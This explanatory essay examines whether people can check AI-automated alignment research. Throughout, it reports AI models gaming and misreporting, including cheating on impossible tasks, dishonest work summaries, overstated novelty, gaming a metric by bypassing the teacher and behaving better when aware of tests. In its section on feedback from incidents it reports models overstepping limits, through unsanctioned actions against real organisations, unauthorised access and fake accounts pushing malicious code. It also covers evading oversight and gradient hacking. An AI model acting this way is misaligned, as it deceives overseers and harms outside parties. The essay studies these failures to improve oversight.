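A minority of research tasks are impossible, and neither the agent nor the reviewer knows in advance which ones. Suppose an agent solves every solvable task and cheats successfully on 40 percent of the rest. If 100 of its 1,000 tasks have no solution, it will report 940 successes, of which 40 (about 4 percent) are false. If 900 have no solution, it will report 460 successes, of which 360 (about 78 percent) are false. A company that gives its agents harder problems should therefore trust their reported successes less, even if the agents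 cheat on impossible tasks at the same rate as before.

SciIntegrity-Bench, cited by Liu and colleagues, tests AI research systems in situations where finishing the task conflicts with research integrity. The systems failed or produced flawed work in 34.2 percent of 231 runs. The benchmark's designers deliberately chose difficult situations, so the rate in ordinary research is probably lower.

A milder fault is overstating what the work achieved. Bowkis and colleagues list overselling incomplete work among the errors that current models make. Models have improved here too. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's system card for these models gives a rate of 4.6 percent for dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2 percent for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. A reviewer can often catch a false summary by comparing it with the code.

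Overstated novelty is harder to catch, because the reviewer has to know the earlier literature. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's November 2026 system card on a biology exercise in which teams of experts worked with Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic found that the model overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work, and described such lapses of judgement as "subtle yet pervasive". A report with this fault may contain no false statement about the experiments, but it would still mislead a manager who has to decide which results deserve more money.

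### Mistakes that people rarely make

Experienced reviewers know where people tend to go wrong and check there first. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI agents will make "alien mistakes" that do not resemble human ones, and that reviewers may miss these mistakes even if they are easy to fix.

For example, an agent might write a test for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of a hidden goal, and save it in a file called scheming_test.py. If the model being tested can see the file name, it can detect that this is a test and may behave better than it otherwise would. The agent then reports that the model passed. A reviewer could read the scenario, the scoring rule and the results and find nothing wrong.

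This matters because current models do act on the belief that they are being tested. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity examine transcripts of automated tests. In 43 percent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, signs of test awareness were linked to a specific choice the model made. Cheema points out that Anthropic gives little indication of how this awareness changed the models' behaviour, so the test results could be too favourable by a little or by a lot.

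The file name is a weak example of an alien mistake, because programmers often put the word "test" in file names and human researchers also let answers slip into the text of their benchmarks. Bowkis and colleagues also describe a subtler leak. Models can sometimes identify who wrote a text from faint clues in its style, so the phrasing of a test scenario might reveal that it is a test. A human reviewer would not think to check for these clues and could not see them.

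Luo and colleagues observed that Agent Laboratory tended to pick the first four benchmarks on a list. A reviewer who suspected a biased choice would look for a preference for easy benchmarks, but in any one paper the four choices would look like a reasonable mixture. The pattern became obvious only over hundreds of runs. It did little harm in that experiment because the list was in random order. If the list had run from easy to hard, the results would have been inflated just as they are by deliberate cherry-picking.

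The notes on Mythos Preview mention other odd behaviour, including citing sources that the model had not consulted and retrying a failed action hundreds of times. People also cite papers they have not read, but few would repeat a failed experiment hundreds of times without asking why it failed. If one attempt succeeded by luck, a report that described only that attempt would look normal.

Reviewers can learn to expect such mistakes. Once someone has noticed that agents favour the first items on a list, a company can shuffle every list and check whether the results change. But each new model may have its own biases, and reviewers need time to discover them.

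### Arguments beyond the reader

Some errors survive even when a reviewer reads every line carefully. A well-known false proof concludes that all horses are the same colour. It starts with a single horse, which is the same colour as itself. If the horses in any group of n share a colour, then in a group of n + 1, the first n horses share a colour and so do the last n. The horses in the middle belong to both groups, so all n + 1 must match.

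The reasoning works at every step except from one horse to two, where there are no horses in the middle. A reader who pictures five horses will find nothing wrong. Readers can tell there is a fault because the conclusion is absurd, and most can then find it because the proof is only a few lines long. A fault in a long proof of a plausible result would be harder to find, because readers would have less reason to suspect it and more lines to check.

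Language models have produced compelling but false proofs. As an example, Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Feldman and Karbasi gave a model easy conjectures to prove. Models have become much better at mathematics since then, and a computer can check a proof written in a suitable formal language. But most arguments in AI safety research are not proofs. They include claims such as "this experiment on a small model tells us how a large one will behave", which no computer can check line by line.

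Readers of a false proof at least know what the words mean, but reviewers of AI-written safety assessments may not. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to eventually write much of the evidence that a new AI system is safe, and expect these assessments to drift towards concepts and structures that people do not know. They compare human researchers at that stage to a funding body evaluating the results of a grant.

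Funders often support work that they cannot follow in detail. They rely on other experts, the researcher's record and whether the results hold up in use. These checks are weaker for an AI safety argument that no person understands. There may be no independent human experts to ask, and a good record on easier problems may not carry over to harder ones. A company deciding on a release also often cannot wait to see whether a result holds up, as a funder can.

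A reviewer could ask the agent to restate the argument in familiar terms. This will help if only the vocabulary is unfamiliar. But if the argument depends on an unfamiliar concept, a simpler version has to leave that concept out, and the reviewer may approve a different argument from the one the company relies on.

### What reviewers of human research catch

Human research also contains many hidden errors, and reviewers miss most of the ones that experimenters plant. In the best-known experiment, researchers added nine major errors to each of three reports of medical trials. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* says that they invited 607 reviewers. The reviewers worked for the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal, and between 418 and 522 of them assessed each report. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine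 errors, depending on the report. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* notes that nearly a quarter of them found one or none.

A single reviewer's chance of noticing a given error, d in the sampling formula, was about 0.3. Journals normally use more than one reviewer, and three who judged independently would together catch 66 percent of errors, though reviewers probably tend to miss the same ones.

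These errors were also relatively easy to find, because the evidence for them was in the text. According to *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, peer reviewers seldom have a paper's data or code, and would rarely have time to check them. In its example, a paper reports a relative risk of 1.70 (a 70 percent increase) when the true estimate is 1.07 (a 7 percent increase). Someone would probably notice such an error in a study's main result, but a typical study reports dozens of estimates, and a reader can't tell from the paper that one of them is wrong.

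Published corrections show that serious errors get past reviewers. *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial* examined 127 articles included in reviews of medical evidence. Journals had issued corrections for 24 of them, or 19 percent. The corrections listed 38 errors, six of them major. One article had reported an improvement as statistically significant when it was not. These figures exclude errors that nobody has noticed or admitted.

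Whole fields can also overlook an error when reviewers share the author's assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues mention the luminiferous aether, a medium that 19th-century physicists believed carried light waves. A reviewer of the time would have had no reason to object to a paper that assumed the aether existed. Physicists gave up the idea only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905.

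Reviewers detect so few errors that their acceptance of a paper is weak evidence that AI-written research is sound. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* that a paper by The AI Scientist passed the first round of peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. This shows that the paper looked like acceptable workshop research, but it is much weaker evidence that the code did what the paper claimed.

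For code, the closest comparison is the experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which students caught about 70 percent of the wrong programs written by a model that had not yet gone through RLHF. The *BMJ* reviewers caught 30 percent of errors, but the students' task was easier in some ways. They could run the programs, and they only had to decide whether each one was wrong, not find every fault in it.

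Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in automated research to be harder to spot than errors in human research. The peer review studies don't show whether this is true, because none tested the same reviewers on human and AI work with comparable faults. One clear advantage of automated research is that a company can have its agents save every run and every version of the code, which few human scientists do. Its reviewers could then see far more than the *BMJ*'s reviewers did, if they had time to look.

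## Errors that arise when many results are combined

A company could check every study perfectly and still draw the wrong conclusion when it combines them. If the studies share a false assumption, they will all mislead in the same direction. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) think this could happen when a company decides whether a new AI system is safe.

### The overall safety assessment

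An overall safety assessment combines all the evidence about a new system. It might be a formal argument, a long risk report or one person's judgement. Such assessments should be calibrated, meaning that about 2 percent of the systems given a 2 percent chance of being unsafe are unsafe.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a real assessment of a similar kind, although it rates the risk in words. Its section on misalignment makes eight claims. The first is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them deliberately evade its oversight. Several later claims depend on the first. Anthropic treats not having seen certain kinds of misbehaviour as evidence that they are absent, which makes sense only if the models could not have hidden them. The report's limitations section includes the possibility that Anthropic has underestimated these capabilities.

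Turning the evidence into a rating also takes judgement. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's method as "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe", but thinks it usually leads to good decisions and tentatively agrees with the company's current rating of "low" for misalignment.

In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of AI helps to assess the next. Agent 0 produces evidence that Agent 1 is safe, Agent 1 helps to assess Agent 2, and so on up to systems far beyond human ability. Developers hope each step is small enough for the previous agent to manage. But if developers wrongly approve an unsafe system, it will help to write the assessment of its successor. So when they assess a system, they also have to estimate whether people will be able to check its research well enough to assess the next one.

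Small risks add up along a chain of assessments. If each of ten assessments had an independent 2 percent chance of approving an unsafe system, the chance of at least one such mistake would be 18 percent. If all ten had the same weakness, the chance of at least one mistake would be lower, but a mistake at the first step would probably recur at the later ones.

### Where shared errors come from

Ten papers by ten agents may be more like ten papers by one author, because the agents can be copies of a single model. Even different models may have been trained on the same data or with the same reward model. If that reward model overrated tidy results, every agent trained with it would tend to overrate them too.

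AI reviewers can share the agents' weaknesses. *Risk Report* includes a section in which Claude reviews Anthropic's assessment of Claude models. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to measure how well one source's errors match what another model is inclined to believe:

H = −Σ ν(v) · log q(v)

Here v is a wrong answer, ν(v) is the share of the source's errors that take that form, and q(v) is the probability the receiving model assigned to that answer beforehand. The sum runs over all wrong answers. If the source always makes the same mistake, H is 0.7 when the receiving model already gave that answer a 50 percent chance of being true, and 4.6 when it gave it a 1 percent chance. Under the paper's simplest assumption about how models weigh evidence, the receiving model adopts the source's errors more often when H is lower, so two sources that are wrong equally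 often can do different amounts of damage.

Human reviewers share biases too, and an outside reviewer may adopt a company's assumptions. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew solely on the report, and the reviewers call it relatively lightweight. Such a review can find weak reasoning but is less likely to find a false statement about what happened inside the company.

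Researchers can also share a method or a theory. For example, tests of a model's behaviour usually assume that it acts in the test as it would elsewhere. Anthropic cautions that simulated deployments are never perfect replicas of real ones. According to cheema, test awareness that shapes a model's choices has become more common in recent Claude models. If this awareness makes models behave better, it could inflate the results of hundreds of tests at once.

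Anthropic has already found one such assumption to be false. It had filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they were not running on those contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's assessment, reports that Anthropic revised an earlier risk rating after discovering the gap. An estimate that relied on the filters for those chats would have been too favourable even if every test of the filters had been accurate.

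### Ten studies that all favour "safe"

Suppose a company starts with even odds that a new system is safe. It has ten studies, each of which favours "safe" with probability 0.9 if the system is safe and 0.3 if it is not. All ten favour "safe". If the studies are independent, the probabilities of this result are:

P(all ten | safe) = 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349

P(all ten | unsafe) = 0.3¹⁰ = 0.0000059

Because the starting odds were even, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the system is unsafe as the second number divided by the sum of both:

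P(unsafe | all ten) = 0.0000059 / (0.349 + 0.0000059) = 0.000017

That is about 0.002 percent, or 1 in 59,000.

Now suppose that all ten studies assume the system cannot tell when someone is testing it, and that there is a 20 percent chance this is false. If it is false, an unsafe system behaves well in the tests and passes each study with probability 0.9, just like a safe one. The probability of ten favourable results from an unsafe system now has two parts:

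P(all ten | unsafe) = 0.8 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.0000047 + 0.0697 = 0.0697

The figure for a safe system is still 0.349, so:

P(unsafe | all ten) = 0.0697 / (0.349 + 0.0697) = 0.167

The chance that the system is unsafe is about 17 percent, nearly 10,000 times the first estimate. Almost all of this comes from the case where the assumption is false. The favourable results also raise the chance that the assumption is false from 20 percent to 33 percent, because an unsafe system would hardly ever pass all ten studies if the assumption were true.

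The answer depends heavily on the 20 percent figure, which is a guess. If the figure were 5 percent, the chance that the system is unsafe would be just under 5 percent.

### More studies and closer checking

More studies of the same kind barely change the result. The table shows the chance that the system is unsafe after different numbers of studies that all favour "safe".

| Number of studies | If the studies are independent | With a 20% chance that the shared assumption is false |
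|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 32% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 16.9% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 16.7% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 16.7% |

If q is the chance that the assumption is false, the risk cannot fall below q/(1 + q), which is one sixth here. Testing the assumption would help far more. If the company could show that the assumption had only a 2 percent chance of being false, the risk would fall to about 2 percent with the same ten studies.

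More research still helps if a false assumption only weakens the studies. If an unsafe system would then pass each study with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9, ten favourable results would leave a risk of about 0.3 percent, and further studies would reduce it. The risk stays the same only when the studies cannot distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones at all.

Checking the studies one by one will not reveal the problem, even if each report states its uncertainty correctly. Each study on its own has a 0.42 chance of favouring an unsafe system (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9), and a reviewer could confirm that figure for all ten. But someone who then multiplied the ten results as if they were independent would get a risk of about 0.05 percent instead of the correct 17 percent.

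Comparing the studies in pairs may not be enough either. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can depend on each other even if no two of them do. Suppose each of three papers has an even chance of being wrong, and the number of wrong papers is always one or three. Learning that one paper is wrong doesn't change the chance that either of the others is wrong. But all three are wrong a quarter of the time, twice as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

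Errors in different studies can suddenly become linked. For example, many studies might ignore the possibility of gradient hacking, in which a model influences its own training to protect its goals. If a new model learned to do this, the conclusions of all those studies could become wrong at once.

### When many studies use one measure

A shared measure can connect studies that otherwise have nothing in common. The nine Anthropic agents that worked on weak models teaching strong ones all tried to raise a score that human researchers had invented, called performance gap recovered:

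PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The three quantities are the accuracies of three models. The "teacher" is the weak model, the "student" is the strong model after learning from the teacher, and the "ceiling" is the strong model trained on correct answers. If their accuracies are 60, 81 and 90 percent, the student has recovered 0.7 of the gap between teacher and ceiling. The score measures how accurate the student became but not how it learned, so an agent could raise the score by bypassing the teacher, and one agent did this.

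Bowkis and colleagues think flaws will be harder to spot in measures that agents invent. Suppose an agent measures honesty by asking a model each question in two different wordings and counting how often the answers agree. A model that tells the same lie both times gets a perfect score. If fifty later studies test training methods meant to raise this score, every increase they report may be correct and still show nothing about honesty. Some methods that raise the score may even make models lie more consistently.

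If each of the fifty studies used its own measure, and each measure had a 2 percent chance of being badly flawed, about one study would probably be wrong, and the others might contradict it. If all fifty shared one measure, there would be a 2 percent chance that a flawed measure affected all of them and a 98 percent chance that none were affected. The average number of affected studies is one in both cases, but if the shared measure is flawed, there are no unaffected studies to contradict the rest.

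Shared measures also have advantages. They let researchers compare methods, and a company can examine one measure much more thoroughly than fifty. A widely used measure is therefore a good place to focus scarce human attention, provided the people examining it can understand it.

### Feedback before and after release

Bowkis and colleagues think later work corrects shared errors well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. They think alignment research is in a worse position than most science to correct such errors, because the most direct test of a safety assessment is to release a system that may be dangerous.

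*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes a trade-off between safe feedback and direct feedback. Testing a drug in a petri dish is safe but may reveal little about how it affects patients, while giving it to patients is informative but may kill them. Research on making AI more capable has useful steps in between. For example, a developer can train a system to trade with imaginary money before it trades with real money. Bad research ideas also eventually lead to poor benchmark scores. But nobody can safely test an alignment method by releasing a superintelligence that might be dangerous.

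But companies can first release a system to a few users with limited access, and they can learn from weaker systems whose failures are survivable. Events in 2026 support this argument. In a UK AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In four other incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems after a testing partner mistakenly connected the models to the internet.

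These failures led to changes. AISI no longer gives models internet access as standard in such tests. Anthropic described improvements to its containment and monitoring in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", as explained in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Alignment research therefore gets some feedback from failures that people can survive and learn from.

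Feedback can be slow. One of the four cybersecurity incidents took place in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, because an AI-run search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much larger search of 481 million transcripts, in which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That is reassuring about similar failures, but less so about misbehaviour that Claude tends to overlook.

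Feedback can also be ambiguous. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of better training or awareness of being tested. If it is awareness, the test results improved while the assumption that models behave the same way outside tests was becoming less true.

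*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that developers have so far met only the easy version of the problem, because people can readily verify that the misbehaving models are misaligned. How much these cases teach about stronger systems depends partly on whether AI changes gradually. A commenter on Griffin's post replied that progress has been rapid but continuous, with smaller gaps between models as companies release them more often. But Anthropic lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its own assessment.

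In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about the experimental part of the work because much of it looks to him like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He is less hopeful about conceptual questions that experiments cannot settle. Whether a result from a weak system applies to a much stronger one is partly such a question.

In the worked example, a limited release could be worth more than another hundred studies. Suppose it would expose half of all unsafe systems, whether or not the shared assumption is true, and would never raise a false alarm. If nothing went wrong during the release, the risk would fall from 17 percent to 9 percent. But the risk would not fall if an unsafe system behaved well during the release for the same reason it behaved well in the studies.

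### Mapping and condensing the evidence

One proposed remedy is to map how the pieces of evidence depend on each other. Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks, which engineers have proposed for safety arguments. In such a network, each uncertain claim is a point with a table of probabilities, and arrows show which claims affect which others. For the ten studies, the network would have one point for whether the system is safe, another for whether the shared assumption is true, and an arrow from each to every study. Calculating the risk from this network takes the same steps as above and gives 17 percent.

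People drawing the map must write down the shared assumption and assign it a probability, which also shows them what to test next. But the map includes only the connections someone has thought of, and the number of possible connections grows quickly with the number of studies. Ten studies have 45 pairs and 1,013 possible groups of two or more, while 2,000 reports have nearly two million pairs. An assessor can add a point to the map for an unknown shared flaw, though its probability would again be a guess.

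Methods that break a judgement into smaller questions, such as debate between AI systems, have the same difficulty when someone has to combine the answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing how well agents predict sets of related events, which requires them to account for how the events are connected.

Another way to simplify the problem is to use fewer pieces of evidence. A company could ask an agent to pick the ten most important reports out of 2,000, but it would then have to trust the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues instead propose "compactification", in which an agent produces a few new studies designed to capture what the whole body of research found. A second agent sees only the new studies and tries to predict the conclusions of the original reports. The first agent gets a higher score when these predictions are more accurate, and developers could use that score in training.

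People could then read ten studies closely instead of skimming 2,000 reports, and would have fewer connections to work out. Unlike an ordinary summary, the new studies would also be tested for how much they left out. But the test measures agreement with the original research, whether or not that research was right. If all 2,000 reports relied on a false assumption, new studies with a perfect score would repeat the mistake, although people might notice the assumption more easily in ten studies.

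The score could also hide an important exception. Suppose 1,999 reports favour "safe" and one describes a serious failure. New studies that left out the failure could still let the second agent predict 99.95 percent of the conclusions correctly. Developers could give such results more weight, but they would first have to know which results mattered most.

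## Whether checking is easier than producing

People often judge work they could not have done themselves. A passenger can tell that a plane has landed safely without knowing how to fly it. If research is like this, people could supervise automated researchers more capable than themselves.

Jan Leike has defended this view for years. His essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, written while he was at OpenAI, gives it as one of five reasons for optimism. He also told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, "including alignment research". He therefore expected AI systems to be able to take over parts of that research.

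### What the claim means

The AI researcher Jason Wei gives two standard examples of work that is easier to check than to produce in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. A Sudoku puzzle takes a long time to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute. A website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but people can quickly see whether it works.

A person can fully check a completed Sudoku by confirming that each row, column and box contains every digit once. Uploading a photo to a site like Instagram is only a partial check, because it shows that the site worked once but not whether it leaks passwords or fails when ten million people log in.

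"Easier" can mean that checking takes less effort or that people do it more reliably. The reviewers in the *BMJ* experiment spent less time on each report than a medical trial takes, but they found only about a third of the planted errors. To supervise an automated researcher, people need to reach the right verdict in the time they have. This is harder when training has selected for work that wins approval, because a wrong answer selected for being convincing is usually harder to spot than a random one.

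John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks this question explains much of the difference between his outlook and Paul Christiano's. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he guesses that Christiano considers solutions generally easy to verify, which would make delegation workable. Wentworth disagrees, citing the ordinary goods in his house as counterexamples. He expects that a close look at most of them would reveal faults he did not notice when he bought them. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers overlook.

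Still, Wentworth's chairs presumably support the people who sit in them. Buyers usually get the qualities they can check, so his example is mainly a warning about the qualities they can't. The safety of an AI system could easily be one of them.

Theoretical computer science has examples where checking is easier than producing and examples where it is harder. Most experts believe that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. But anyone can write a program that eventually stops, while no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will stop. A reviewer can avoid this problem by rejecting any program that does not obviously stop and asking for a simpler one. However, the simplest good solution to a hard research problem may still be too difficult for the reviewer to check, and a company that rejects everything unclear may fall behind one that doesn't.

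Another argument for Leike's view is that if people could not recognise good alignment research, they could not choose between human proposals either, and the field would be in trouble even without automation. However, training on human feedback is close to writing thousands of versions of a proposal and submitting the one that reviewers like best, which human researchers do not usually do.

### Finding a flaw and judging the whole

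A single flaw is enough to invalidate a proof or make a program insecure. AI help with checking is most promising for such work, because an assistant can search a million lines and point to the flawed one. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike argued that deciding whether a reported bug is real is much easier than finding it. In another talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he described this idea as the common theme of scalable oversight, methods meant to let people judge work they could not judge alone.

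Suppose a reviewer working alone notices 30 percent of serious faults. Suppose also that an AI assistant finds 80 percent of them, and that the reviewer recognises 90 percent of the assistant's correct reports as correct. Together they catch 72 percent. The reviewer needs to understand only the part of the work around each reported fault, so the assistant helps when there is too much work to inspect, and sometimes when the work is hard to understand.

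However, the assistant can only help show that work is bad, by finding flaws that the reviewer can confirm. When it reports none, the reviewer has to trust that it searched well to conclude that the work is good. In the example, 28 percent of faults remain, and the reviewer can't tell which pieces of work contain them.

Other work has no decisive flaw to find. Suppose a reviewer has to choose between two research plans. An AI assistant points out that the first uses small models, and the plan's author agrees. The reviewer still has to weigh this against the second plan's vaguer goal, and would have to weigh any further points the assistant raised. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith focuses on how some parts of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others, and is most hopeful about the easier parts.

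### A proof that nobody read in full

The best example of successful checking comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function ζ, which encodes the prime numbers:

If ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is ½.

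*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge posted a four-page note and the proof itself instead of publishing a paper. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A full-time reader spending ten seconds on each line would need more than 23 years to read it, but the Lean community certified the proof as correct the day after he posted it.

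This was possible because the proof is formal. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The computer checks only whether the rules allow each step, so it doesn't need an explanation of why the author took it.

People still had to make sure the computer was checking the right thing. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they ruled out four possible problems.

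| Possible problem | How people ruled it out |
|---|---|
| The formal statement is not the Riemann hypothesis | Experts had already vetted the statement, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library |
| The code does not compile | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same raw proof |
| The code proves a different theorem | Two independent tools compared its theorem with the one in Mathlib |
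| The checking program accepts a false proof | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof |

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, reports separate checks in which all 175,187 files compiled and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also scanned the files for anything that might introduce an unproved assumption. He used Claude Code, which is made by the company whose AI found the proof, but this matters little because he published the scripts and anyone can repeat the checks.

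### The statement, the definitions and the checker

A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one people intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, gives two lines of code that appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false.

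That mistake is harmless because nobody can prove a false statement in Lean, assuming the checker works. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove would be worse. If the code covered only multiples of 4 as values of n, the statement would be true and far easier to prove, since Fermat settled the case n = 4. Lean would accept the proof, and someone would have to read the statement to see that it was not Fermat's Last Theorem.

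Reading the statement can be a large job in itself. According to Xena, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The formal statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 crucial lines of definitions, which an AI system wrote. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works.

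The label "checked in Lean" can also mislead people who do not look at what the code proves. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main result. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Formal checking is still worth having, since OpenAI's three retracted papers, which had a sign error, had no Lean code.

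People still have to trust the checker. Lean relies on a small program called the kernel, and mathematicians also use independently written checkers, because two programs are unlikely to have the same bug. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding such bugs, and some people worried that agents would exploit one instead of writing a real proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) calls this worry theoretical because he had not seen an agent try it without being asked. He still wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. That guarantee assumes the standard axioms of set theory, which are much less to take on trust than 17 million lines of AI-written code.

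Checking can also take a lot of computing power. The Xena post describes examining Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at the company's request. The 13 million lines were too much for the author's own computer, so Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled.

People could be sure the Riemann hypothesis was true before they understood why. Two days after the proof came out, Rubinstein had a 265-page working guide to it, written with help from three AI systems, but the guide still relied on 13 unproved hypotheses and for some steps only referred to the Lean code. The argument's second premise, that noticing a fault takes a detailed understanding of the work, is therefore false for formal proofs. A computer can find any gap in the logic, however long or strange the proof is.

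### Why "this system is safe" is different

To prove in Lean that an AI system is safe, someone would first have to write "safe" as a mathematical statement. A simple attempt would be:

For every input x, the output f(x) is not harmful.

Here f is the AI system. Mathematicians can define f exactly, because a neural network is a very long calculation, but they have no exact definition of "harmful". The same paragraph about a virus could help one reader make a vaccine and another make a weapon, so a definition based on the text alone would not work. A full definition would have to describe who reads the output and what they might do with it.

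Bowkis and colleagues define an unsafe system as one with a hidden goal, but this does not solve the problem, because nobody can yet define mathematically which patterns of numbers inside a network count as a goal. Researchers could replace "safe" with a property they can define, such as "never produces any of these 10,000 sentences". Lean might then accept a proof that the system has this property, but the system could still write a dangerous sentence not on the list.

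Mathematicians can spot a misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem because they agree on what the theorem is. Specialists have no similar agreement about what safety is, so they might not recognise a mistake in an AI system's definition of it.

Formal proof could replace some of the human checking in AI research. For instance, agents might rewrite a data-processing program to run faster and prove that the new version always gives the same output as the old one. People would need to check the statement that was proved, but not the new code. Agents might also prove that a program can never write files outside one folder. But for many programs, describing exactly what they should do takes about as much work as writing them.

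### OpenAI's code reviewer

Most code comes without a formal proof, so companies also use AI systems to look for mistakes. OpenAI's CriticGPT, an early attempt from June 2024, was a language model trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. People preferred its criticism to that of human reviewers in 63 percent of cases involving naturally occurring errors, but it sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) says that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and was not suitable for practical use.

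OpenAI later built a code reviewer into Codex, its coding agent. Most earlier reviewers saw only the lines that had changed and perhaps some of the code around them. The Codex reviewer can search the whole codebase and run programs, which helps it find more serious problems and raise fewer false alarms. By late 2025 it was reviewing every proposed change inside OpenAI, as well as more than 100,000 outside changes a day.

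The reviewer commented on 36 percent of the changes written entirely by Codex. Of those comments, 46 percent led to code changes, compared with 53 percent of comments on code written by people. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is about as effective on AI-written code as on human-written code. But the lower rate could mean that the reviewer raises more false alarms on AI-written code, or that people are less willing to revise code they did not write.

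These figures measure how often people found the comments useful, and are weaker evidence about what the reviewer misses. Out of 1,000 changes written by Codex, the reviewer would not comment on 640, and some of those would contain bugs. OpenAI reports that fewer accepted changes later needed a bug fix, which suggests that the reviewer reduces the total number of bugs, but it gives no figure for the reduction.

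OpenAI also tested how many bugs the reviewer finds with less computing power. It collected bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, then gave the new reviewer different amounts of computing power to find them. Even with a small fraction of the computing power used to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs. This supports Leike's claim, at least for code.

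The new reviewer consistently found fewer of the known bugs in AI-written code than in human code, and its performance on AI-written code dropped faster as the budget shrank. The test also left out every bug that both people and the earlier reviewer had missed, so it could not measure how well the new reviewer finds such bugs.

### The same model as writer and reviewer

One possible reason for the worse results is that the same underlying model writes the code and reviews it. While writing, Codex will often avoid or fix the kinds of mistakes it recognises. The remaining mistakes are more likely to be ones it does not recognise, so it may also miss them when reviewing. People make different mistakes, which Codex may find easier to spot. OpenAI did not test this explanation, and AI-written code may simply be harder to review.

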